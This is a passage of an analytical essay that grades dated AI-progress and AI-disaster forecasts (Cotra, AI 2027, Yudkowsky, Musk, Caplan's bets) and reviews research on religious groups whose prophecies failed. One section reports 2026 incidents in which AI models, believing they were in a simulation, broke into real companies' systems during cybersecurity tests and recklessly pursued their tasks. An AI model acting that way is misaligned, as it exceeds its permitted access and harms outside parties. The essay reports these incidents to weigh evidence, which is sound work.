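| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Festival-quality short film: not yet |
| Game design | Two-hour visual novel: probably done | Ten-hour game of high quality: no |
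| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

If each of Cotra's ten predictions had a constant chance of coming true throughout the year, her probabilities imply that about 3.8 should have come true by mid-August. Four had by a lenient count and two by a strict one, so by this test her probabilities were about right or a little high. The count therefore doesn't support her conclusion that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

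Her conclusion rests on how far ahead AI was in particular subjects, above all mathematics. AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, though several readers doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper. Her predicted time horizon for software tasks also looked clearly too low already by early March. She warns that she chose the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She therefore did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events.

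### Responsive or unstable?

Revising a forecast only three months after the last update is better than ignoring new evidence such as METR's report. But dates that move later by years and then earlier by years may also come from a method that magnifies small changes in its inputs.

A revision that the forecaster can predict is a sign of trouble, because someone who expects to give an earlier date next month already has a reason to give it today. In December 2025 Kokotajlo mentioned private information and wrote that he expected his next update to be "towards somewhat shorter timelines", which it was. He may have been waiting to find out how large the change should be, but in the meantime his published date was later than the one he believed.

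Readers can also test whether a forecaster's probabilities move too much. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance. If every later change is the right response to evidence, the squares of all the changes, including the last one to 0% or 100%, should add up on average to 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Moving from 40% to 10% and then to 80% already gives 0.09 + 0.49, or 0.58. One such series could be chance, but a forecaster whose totals are regularly that high is reacting to noise. The AI Futures Project keeps dated copies of its forecasts, so someone could apply this test to a fixed question, such as whether an Automated Coder will exist by the end of 2028.

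The team attributed its April and November 2026 revisions mostly to new measurements, and both moved the dates in the direction the measurements supported. It attributed the December 2025 revision, which moved the dates much later, mostly to repairs to the model. If the team had found those flaws before publishing *AI 2027*, its dates would have moved much less during 2025 and more in 2026. The December revision is good evidence of instability and a reason to put wide margins around the 2027 forecast, which relies partly on the same model.

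It will be hard to tell when AI has reached the superhuman AI researcher milestone, because a direct test would require a company to replace its whole research staff with AI, which none is likely to do. The speed-up is easier to check. The November forecast implies that AI's contribution will keep growing quickly through 2027. If METR repeated its study next summer and still found a speed-up near 1.7, that would be strong evidence against the forecast, whatever the team's median date was by then.

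## Dated predictions of AI disaster

A prediction that AI will cause a disaster makes two claims, one about when a dangerous system will exist and one about what will happen once it does. *AI 2027* has two endings and only one is a catastrophe, so events could follow its timetable exactly without showing which ending is more likely. The chance of a disaster by year T is

P(disaster by T) = P(dangerous AI by T) × P(disaster by T, given dangerous AI by T).

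Few people have predicted an AI disaster by a particular date. Most warnings are about what could happen once human-level AI arrives and give no date for its arrival, so the passing of a particular year can't refute them. A few people did name years that have now passed.

### Yudkowsky's dates from 1999 to 2002

Eliezer Yudkowsky now says that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. In the late 1990s, when he was about twenty, he thought the most likely cause of such a disaster was nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and he wanted AI quickly as protection against it. In *Re: Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a message to a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, he predicted that someone would "reduce the Earth to grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines. He gave no date and thought nanotechnology might arrive at any time or not at all.

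Two months later, Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity has no more than a 30% chance of making it" (quoted in den Otter (1999), *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*). He thought a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015, and in 2003 at the earliest. He gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level.

No such war had happened by 2015, and no such AI existed by 2020. The 30% is harder to grade because it has no deadline. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical post that collects these quotations, treats the 30% as a forecast of at least a 70% chance of extinction from nanotechnology. But the message doesn't attribute the whole 70% to one technology.

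In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target of 2010 for building the AI, but preferred 2005. He called 2010 the probable deadline for building it before more destructive technologies arrived, not the most likely date, and thought it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would both develop more slowly.

By October 2000 his new organisation, the Singularity Institute, was predicting that its own AI would surpass humans "probably around 2008 or 2010". That was at least ten years earlier than the date he had given in March 1999. In a note added to the plan, he attributed the change of strategy to a better understanding of how to design such an AI, which might take fewer resources than he had thought. So he seems to have changed his date because of his own theory, which nobody had yet tested by building anything.

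In 2001, Yudkowsky came closer to a full forecast in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, which described a probability curve that peaked at 2008–2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. His *Re: When Singularity?* (2002) kept the range of 2005 to 2020 and called 2008 to 2015 more likely. If the 2001 figure for 2020 meant less than a 5% chance of any later date, the miss favours, by more than 16 to 1, a rival who gave later dates an 80% chance. If it meant less than a 5% chance for the single year 2020, he may have left plenty of probability for later years, and the miss counts for much less.

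Den Otter had told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating nanotechnology and underestimating the danger from minds far beyond ours, and compared the two to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". Yudkowsky later agreed with the second point. His early disaster dates are therefore evidence about how he judged a dangerous technology, but they weren't predictions of disaster caused by AI.

### Musk's five to ten years

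In November 2014, Elon Musk warned about AI in a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, he wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was "in the five year timeframe", or ten years at most, and that he was not crying wolf. The comment soon disappeared from the site. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reports that he had meant it to be private.

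The five years ended in November 2019 and the ten in November 2024, and AI had caused no disaster by either date. But Musk may not have predicted one. "Seriously dangerous" might mean a catastrophe, or only the existence of a system that could cause one. He also spoke of a risk, and even a 10% chance would fit his words. If he meant 10%, a decade without a disaster is very weak evidence against him.

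His other claim, that people without direct contact with companies such as DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was improving, has proved more accurate. Most scored forecasts of AI capabilities since 2021 have underestimated the pace of progress. *Musk on AGI Timeframes* preserves more of the comment, including his remark that the leading companies believed they could stop bad superintelligences from "escaping into the Internet".

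### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

Some warnings concerned harms much smaller than extinction. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but at first released only a small version. The company feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

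OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model as a precaution and gave no deadline or probability of harm, so this was not a dated forecast. The fear about GPT-2 itself still looks exaggerated. Withholding the model can explain the lack of harm only until November 2019, when OpenAI released it for anyone to download.

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and linked this risk to AI-generated content and upcoming elections.

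Researchers who looked for the damage found little. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, judged that about half of the AI-generated political content they examined wasn't meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive half cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election, but said there was too little data on how such content affects voters. Predictions of obvious disruption were therefore wrong, but a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

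### Betting on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on human extinction can't work, because a pessimist who turns out to be right can't collect. Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet against AI on his exams, therefore paid the pessimist, Yudkowsky, $100 up front. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017).

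Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if an AI disaster killed nearly everyone.

Caplan sees it mainly as a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) will stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 would double in 13 years if invested. At a real rate of 2%, his $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. He therefore gains on average from the bet if the chance that the world ends, p, is below about 35%, since 200 × (1 − p) is then more than 129. Someone could take Caplan's side while thinking the world had a one-in-three chance of ending.

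Yudkowsky's side of the bet is even weaker evidence of what he believes, because a person who would otherwise borrow at 10% should accept $100 on these terms even if they are sure the world will survive. The economist Scott Sumner objected that, apart from the publicity, the bet was just a loan.

Yudkowsky also warned readers not to infer a strong view from the bet. He had lost two large bets in 2016, including one that DeepMind's program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky joked that he was using Caplan's luck to save the world. But he added that his gut had treated survival until 2030 as the most he could reasonably ask for.

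Caplan, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes a second bet with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists then. Colburn must repay double after fewer years than Yudkowsky, so he is paying a higher yearly rate, and his bet is slightly better evidence that he believes his prediction.

In 2008, one of Caplan's readers paid Yudkowsky $10 in a bet. The reader will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the reader gains on average if the chance of both is above 1%. The bet has no deadline, so it mostly tests whether such an AI would be fatal. This bet gets closer to what people disagree about than the 2030 bets do, because those also depend on whether such an AI arrives within a few years.

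### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that the most humanity could now hope for was to "die with dignity". Many readers took this seriously because of who had written it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Ben Garfinkel, 2022) argued that they shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk more than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

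He gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence, but only two were predictions whose dates had passed. One was that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default kill everyone. The other was that Yudkowsky's small team would probably build a superhuman AI by about the same year.

The third came from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team building a "brain in a box in a basement", an AI that needed only a few deep insights and little computing power. It would then rewrite itself and abruptly transform the world. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel thought the growth of deep learning, which uses huge amounts of computation and data, had made Yudkowsky's picture look unlikely. But he noted that Hanson had praised Cyc, an attempt to build AI from hand-written facts, which now looks like a dead end.

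Garfinkel gave two more examples, both about arguments. He thought the case for AI risk in the early 2010s had gaps too large to support the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky recalls giving at the time. He also thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Finally, he complained that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have publicly allowed for these mistakes in his later forecasts.

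Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the examples selectively and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post.

Some readers thought the oldest examples shouldn't count. Yudkowsky had already disowned his writing from before 2003, and one reader compared the nanotechnology prediction to a foolish school essay. Garfinkel later replied that hardly anyone that age concludes a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then founds an organisation to prevent it. He also found the old prediction strikingly similar to the new one. But he conceded that he might drop the example about coherence arguments, and that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky.

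The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but argued that for someone who opens up a new subject "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Many people have better records only because they never made a large claim. Ngo thought we should use Yudkowsky's views mainly to decide which ideas to take seriously, and correct for his overconfidence separately.

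Ngo gave an example in which Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research plan and all other researchers put them at 10%. If we halve Yudkowsky's estimate to 45% and give it 30% of the weight, the combined estimate is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. If we ignore him, it is 10%. Including his view makes the plan look about twice as valuable, which Ngo considered a small difference in such an uncertain field.

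Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the difference can be thousands of times larger. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, a figure he had heard second-hand for Yudkowsky's view, preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them. A funder choosing between the two causes therefore needs a numerical estimate of the chance of doom.

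Shah's point is right for near-certain forecasts, and the early record bears most directly on those. If someone was very confident about a dramatic technology twenty years ago and was wrong, we have a reason to distrust their 99% forecasts now. We have much less reason to expect their errors to run in any particular direction. In 2016 Yudkowsky lost money by underestimating AlphaGo. In 2021 he expected faster progress on the Mathematical Olympiad than Paul Christiano did, and faster progress on transformative AI than Ajeya Cotra did. A record that included these cases would still show overconfidence, but not a habit of always expecting things too soon.

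### What ten quiet years are worth

The false-alarm argument covers more than any one person's record. According to this argument, we should now worry less about AI because people have warned of disaster for years and nothing terrible has happened. How much less we should worry depends on when the disaster was supposed to happen.

Suppose four people each begin with a 10% estimate of disaster over the next hundred years, and then ten years pass quietly.

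| What the person believed at the start | What happened in the ten years | New estimate for the other 90 years |
|---|---|---|
| Danger spread evenly over the century | No disaster | 9.1% |
| Danger only after AGI, which will certainly arrive this century | No AGI | 10% |
| 50% chance of AGI, spread evenly over the century, and a 20% chance that it ends in disaster | No AGI | 9.5% |
| AGI already exists, and nine-tenths of the danger comes in its first ten years | AGI, but no disaster | 1.1% |

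The first person expected one percentage point of the risk in each decade. After a quiet decade, nine points remain out of the 99% of futures without a disaster so far, so their estimate falls to 9.1% (9 ÷ 99). The second person has learned nothing, because the dangerous period hasn't started. For the third, the chance of AGI falls from 50% to 47.4% (45 ÷ 95), and the risk of disaster is a fifth of that, or 9.5%. Only the fourth person should be much less worried, since most of the danger they feared was due in the years that have just passed.

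Most warnings about AI resemble the second or third row. In this example, years without a disaster before AGI therefore lower the estimate by half a percentage point or less. People who cite those years as proof that AI is safe are treating the warnings as if they belonged in the fourth row. But a warning like the one in the second row can't be tested until AGI arrives. People who make such warnings should say what they expect to see first, or at least how long after AGI the danger would last.

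Even a forecaster who judged the risk of rare disasters perfectly would raise mostly false alarms. If a disaster would be a hundred times as bad as taking the precaution that prevents it, we should act whenever the risk is above 1%. When the risk is just over 1%, about 99 out of 100 warnings will be false alarms.

Bostrom makes a similar point about nuclear war in *Existential Risks*. Some of the best-informed people of the Cold War seriously feared a nuclear war that might destroy civilisation. It didn't happen, but people had to base their decisions on the best estimate available at the time. This defence applies to people who warned of a modest risk, but not to anyone who said that the disaster would probably happen by a certain date.

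### The year 2000 problem

Sometimes people prevent a predicted disaster. Many programs in the 1990s stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. In a mailing-list message before 2000, Yudkowsky listed "the Y2K crash" alongside nuclear weapons and biological warfare as an example of how technology makes accidental mass destruction easier. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and only minor failures occurred on 1 January 2000.

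The repairs fixed real faults, but it is harder to say how bad things would have been without them. Countries that did much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. This suggests some of the fear was exaggerated, although those countries may have depended less on computers, and they benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already corrected.

Anyone who credits prevention for the lack of an AI disaster needs a similar comparison, and so far there isn't a good one. Engineers working on the year 2000 problem knew the date and could search programs for the fault and test the repairs in advance, which nobody can yet do for an AI that doesn't exist. Prevention also can't explain why the nanotechnology war Yudkowsky predicted never came, because neither the weapons nor the AI he wanted as protection had arrived by 2015.

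### Why survivors see only false alarms

The record of extinction warnings is also biased, because people can look back on it only if humanity has survived. Suppose people issue ten independent warnings, each of a 10% chance of extinction, and the 10% is exactly right every time. Humanity survives all ten with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the survivors see ten false alarms even though every warning was sound.

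Humanity's survival is good evidence against confident predictions of doom, even though we could not have observed any other outcome. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have lived to see any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. If one forecaster had given humanity a 30% chance of surviving until now and another had given it 99%, our survival would favour the second by 3.3 to 1. If the first had said 90%, the ratio would be only 1.1 to 1, so survival is almost no evidence against modest predictions.

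### What the 2022 tournament can show by 2030

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mostly gave modest estimates. The table shows each group's median forecast of the probability of human extinction by 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
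|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI. But the experts' estimate was about eight times as high as the superforecasters' for AI and seven times as high for nuclear war, although different experts answered the two questions. So the gap may have less to do with special knowledge of AI than with how people who study a danger think about it. The choice of participants also matters, because about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

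The way the organisers asked for tiny probabilities could also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect on the tournament was probably smaller, because most of the experts had already thought the subject through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Nobody has tested this.

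The superforecasters' low figure of 0.38% also depended on when they expected AGI. When asked to assume that it would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, to above 1.5%. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. In 2026, superforecasters on a different panel gave a median date of 2047, assuming AGI came this century. If the tournament's superforecasters now agreed with that panel, they would need a much higher extinction estimate to be consistent, even if their view of how dangerous AGI would be hadn't changed.

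Survival to 2030 will not settle who was right about extinction, because nearly everyone expected humanity to survive that long. The superforecasters gave AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction by then. Even survival to 2100 would be only about 1.03 times as likely under their 0.38% estimate for that date as under the experts' 3%.

In 2030, people can score the forecasts about steps that might lead to a disaster, along with several others about society. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, the share of adults in rich countries who work or look for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. Participants also forecast whether nuclear weapons would cause significant casualties, and how many international health emergencies would kill at least 10,000 people.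 Both groups expected about two such emergencies. The institute will then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. It found no such link on the earlier questions.

### Lesser harms that have already happened

Smaller accidents provide better evidence because people survive to record them. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

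This is a mild version of what Musk worried about in 2014, and it came nearly two years after his ten-year limit. The models weren't superintelligent, and they got out through a human mistake. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic nevertheless judged their behaviour misaligned. They had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

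How much the incidents should raise someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how surprising they were. Suppose such incidents had a 90% chance of happening by now if fears of losing control of AI are right, and a 45% chance if AI is manageable, because capable hacking software and careless set-ups are bound to cause accidents. The incidents would then be twice as likely if the fears are right, which would raise a 10% estimate to about 18%. A sceptic who thought the incidents just as likely even if AI is manageable has no reason to change their estimate.

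An attempt by the model to hide the attack from the testers would have been stronger evidence. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may well attack a real company during a test, but that mistake alone wouldn't explain hiding the attack.

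## Studies of religious groups whose prophecies failed

When someone predicts an AI disaster by a certain date and keeps warning of it after the date passes, critics often compare them to the leader of a doomsday sect. Many of these comparisons draw on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter claimed that committed believers respond to a failed prophecy by believing more firmly and recruiting harder. There are now good reasons to doubt that claim, including some from the psychologists' own notes.

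### The group that waited for a flood

Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate much of North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her closest followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists learnt of the group from a newspaper and joined it with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

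The saucers didn't arrive at any of the times the group expected them, and the flood didn't come. Early on 21 December Martin announced that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had been turning reporters away now telephoned them with this "Christmas message". On Christmas Eve they sang carols and waited for the saucers again. The book describes a sudden burst of recruiting by people who had shown little interest in it before.

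In 1957 Festinger used the case to support a general theory of cognitive dissonance. When two of a person's beliefs conflict, the person feels discomfort and looks for a way to reduce it. Nobody in Martin's house could deny that the flood hadn't come. Giving up the belief would also have hurt, especially for Laughead, who had lost his job over it. Winning converts offered another way out, because a belief seems more plausible when more people share it. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, list the five conditions under which Festinger and his co-authors expected this to happen:

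1. Members believe the prediction with deep conviction.
2. They have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough to fail clearly.
4. There is undeniable evidence that it failed.
5. Members have the support of other believers.

### Kelly's search of the archives

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly disputes almost every part of the story, which he checked against Festinger's newly unsealed papers, UFO magazines of the period and Martin's later teachings.

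The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. In April and May, Martin wrote down messages from space that told her to "spread the news", and the Laugheads planned a book of her teachings. The psychologists reported that none of the fifty or more editors who received Laughead's first warning published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September. Riecken, one of the psychologists, noted on 18 December that newspaper publicity had "led to a great deal of proselytizing".

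*When Prophecy Fails* also treats similar behaviour differently depending on when it happened. In early December, a salesman of cemetery plots called at the house, and Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book places this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had first failed to arrive, Martin talked to an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book presents this as an example of the group's recruiting technique.

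The group soon broke up after the flood failed to come. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting and thought nobody wanted to lead. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested to the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted".

Kelly calls Martin's remark a recantation, which is a little strong. Martin and Laughead gave up the literal prediction, but they used the kind of excuse that other groups have used to rescue theirs. Martin's later silence about the prophecy is better evidence that she had abandoned it. She taught new followers for decades as Sister Thedra, and none of the 24 volumes of teachings that they compiled defends or describes the prophecy.

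The researchers had also interfered. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called "Brother Henry". On the night of 20 December he mocked her first attempt to explain the missing saucers and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead told him how much he had given up and said "I can't afford to doubt", which the psychologists took as confirmation of their theory. Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the Christmas message.

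Kelly concludes that Riecken drove these events. Riecken clearly influenced them, but Martin had already offered one new message before he walked out, so she was trying to save the prophecy without his help. Other observers interfered too. One claimed to have dreamt of a rescue from a flood and later faked messages from space for a member. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the authors and their observers made up about a third of the group.

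So we can no longer use the Chicago group as an example of people who recruited harder after a prophecy failed, or who kept believing it for long. The group is still an example of short-lived reinterpretation, because members repeated the Christmas message for several days. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly could have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened afterwards. But Kelly points out that Festinger and his co-authors had set a narrower standard. The preacher William Miller had predicted that Christ would return in 1844. Festinger and his co-authors thought the failure refuted only that particular claim, and they didn't expect Miller's followers to give up Christianity.

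### Dissonance in the laboratory

The theory of dissonance never depended on the Chicago group alone, but two of its main experimental designs have also run into trouble.

In one test of cognitive dissonance theory, people write an essay that argues against their own opinion. Some feel free to refuse and others don't. The theory predicts that those who feel free will change their opinions more, because the others can tell themselves that they had no choice. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment with 39 research teams and found no significant difference between the two groups (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). People who argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote about something neutral, but they may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments, which doesn't require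 dissonance.

A critic objects in *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* that the teams never mention a pilot study, which could have shown whether their procedure created dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers (2024) responds to such comments by arguing that the older literature also has serious problems, including many studies too small to detect the effects they tested.

In the other design, people rate several items, choose between two they like about equally, and then rate them again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, as if to justify the choice. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain why this is weak evidence that choosing changes preferences. Ratings are imprecise, and the choice shows which item the person already preferred, so the second ratings would tend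 to move apart even if nobody's preferences had changed.

A critic therefore can't cite dissonance theory as a settled law and conclude that a forecaster who missed a date must have become more committed to the prediction. But this evidence doesn't show that people accept bad news calmly.

### How groups explain a missed date

Excuses are much better documented than increased recruiting. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) starts from three responses that the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt had described. A group may admit that it got the date wrong, blame someone for delaying the event, or claim that the prophecy came true at least in part. Melton thinks most groups settle on the third. They decide that the event took place on a spiritual level, where nobody can check it, and they rebuild their confidence together through prayer, singing and testimony.

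The Millerites are the best-known case. William Miller had about 50,000 followers by one estimate, and the last of his dates for Christ's return was 22 October 1844. Miller confessed his error when it passed, but most of his followers still expected Christ to return soon. On the morning of 23 October, one of them, Hiram Edson, decided that Christ had entered the inner room of a temple in heaven the day before, rather than leaving it for earth as Miller had expected. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members, grew from this reinterpretation.

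Melton says that most Millerites gradually accepted Edson's view, but this can't have happened quickly. The Seventh-day Adventist Church had only about 3,500 members when it was founded in 1863. Other Millerites had joined different Adventist groups or gone back to their old churches.

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear war. About 135 members went into fallout shelters on 4 July and stayed for 42 days. When they came out, they reread their leader's prophecies and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack, and that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn a complacent world. They made no extra effort to recruit, although reporters were watching and they had plenty of chances to do so.

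Balch and his colleagues followed a small sect in Montana, the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant, for much longer. The sect expected a nuclear war to begin on 29 April 1980. Between then and 1995, its leader, Leland Jensen, and his deputy, Neal Chase, set twenty dates for the final battle or for smaller disasters leading up to it. Balch and his colleagues recorded seven kinds of explanation for the failures.

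| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| The prediction came true spiritually | A "spiritual stone" struck the earth in 1986, when Halley's comet didn't |
| Another event fulfilled it | Calls from reporters as far away as Australia fulfilled a verse in Revelation |
| The leaders miscalculated | The 1993 World Trade Center bombing came "a season" after the date for a nuclear attack on New York |
| It was a prediction, not a prophecy | The leaders only interpreted the Bible, and people make mistakes |
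| They had a duty to warn | Silence would have left "the blood of the people" on their hands |
| God granted a reprieve | Members had more time to recruit the 144,000 people who would enter God's kingdom |
| God was testing members | Jensen called the 1980 date "God's fire drill" |

In October 1994, after many failed dates, Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record".

Jensen and Chase behaved much as Festinger would have predicted. After each failure they sent out more press releases and urged members to recruit, but the members didn't. In 1980 members had built shelters and handed out thousands of leaflets, and the prediction met all five of Festinger's conditions, but after it failed they stopped recruiting altogether. At the first meeting afterwards, Jensen told them to teach as never before and brought a large box of books to distribute, but nobody took one.

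Over the next fifteen years the members stayed loyal to Jensen but paid less and less attention to the dates. They began to explain failures in advance, saying that God might be testing them again or that Jensen was "only a man". They built no shelters for the later dates and filled their time with committees, a choir and a television programme. By 1996 Balch and his co-workers could find only one member who still placed much weight on the predictions. A former official of the group said that most members would be shocked if one came true.

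### How often groups survive

Melton wrote that times of testing "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". The sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the case studies in 1999 and agreed that many groups survive, though he thought Festinger had exaggerated the role of recruiting. According to Dawson, the survivors had in common strong support among members, leaders who quickly offered a convincing explanation, a body of belief much larger than the prophecy, and a prophecy vague enough to reinterpret.

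*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that a failed prophecy usually ends the group, and that scholars missed this because of survivorship bias. A group that lasts leaves members, buildings and books to study, but a group that collapses in a month may leave nothing. Suppose 70 of 100 groups collapse after a failed prophecy, and scholars hear about 10% of the collapsed groups and 80% of the survivors. They would know of 7 collapses and 24 survivals, and would conclude that 77% of groups survive when only 30% do.

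Kelly also rechecked the cases counted in the earlier reviews. Of five groups that Melton treated as survivors, two had collapsed immediately, one had lost many members and one can't be traced. Dawson had listed a Canadian group as a survivor, although according to his source it no longer existed.

These corrections don't show how often a failed prophecy destroys a group that would otherwise have lasted. Local flying-saucer clubs of the 1950s often closed within months for ordinary reasons, such as quarrels between members. Martin's group also faced police attention, and a court was considering whether Laughead was sane. Festinger and his co-authors blamed these legal troubles for the break-up, while Kelly blames the failed prophecy, but one case can't show which explanation is right. A proper test would compare groups that set dates with similar groups that didn't.

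Researchers chose three of the groups described here before they knew how members would respond, so survivorship bias is less of a problem in these cases. Martin's group dissolved within weeks. The shelter group stayed together and kept its faith, at least during the study. The Montana sect survived but lost its branches in Wyoming and Arkansas after 1980. Three cases are too few to give a survival rate, but ordinary members didn't recruit harder in any of them.

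Jehovah's Witnesses show that a large organisation can survive several failed dates. Many Witnesses expected the end in 1975, because their publications taught that human history would reach 6,000 years that autumn. Kelly cites Richard Singelenberg's study of Dutch Witnesses, which found that the failure harmed recruitment. Zygmunt had found the same for earlier dates. The movement recovered and now has about nine million active members. *How Prophecy Succeeds*, a study of the Witnesses' dates from 1914 to 1975, attributes their changing views more to new readings of biblical chronology than to failed predictions. These causes are hard to separate, because people have more reason to look for a new reading once the old one has failed.

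Kelly also found that groups that take their dates from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better after a failure than groups that rely on one person's revelations. Members can decide that the interpreter made a mistake and still trust the text, while followers of a psychic who gets the date wrong have little else to trust. The Witnesses and the Adventists both fit this finding.

### Offering money to people who expect the end

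Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, announced that the end of the world would begin on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, a group of economists offered some of his followers a choice between money payable before 21 May and money payable after it (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016, *The economics of faith*). They were trying to measure the followers' belief rather than rely on what the followers said, as researchers usually have to.

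Almost all of the Camping followers who were offered the choice preferred $5 at once to any later payment, even $500. Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ's return but had set no date, were willing to wait for a few dollars more. If we ignore ordinary impatience, someone who takes $5 before the date over $500 after it thinks there is less than a 1% chance (5 ÷ 500) that the later payment will be of any use. Camping's followers therefore seem to have believed the prophecy.

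Camping himself responded in several of the ways that Melton and Zygmunt describe. After 21 May he said that the judgement had come spiritually and that the physical end would follow on 21 October. After that date passed too, he admitted in 2012 that he had been wrong and stopped setting dates.

No one has published a similar test of people who expect an AI disaster. The closest is Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, which works too much like a loan to measure belief well. The economists' method works best for people who are nearly certain of one date. Most AI forecasters spread their probability over decades, so even a sincere pessimist would usually take the later and much larger payment.

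### Is AI forecasting a form of prophecy?

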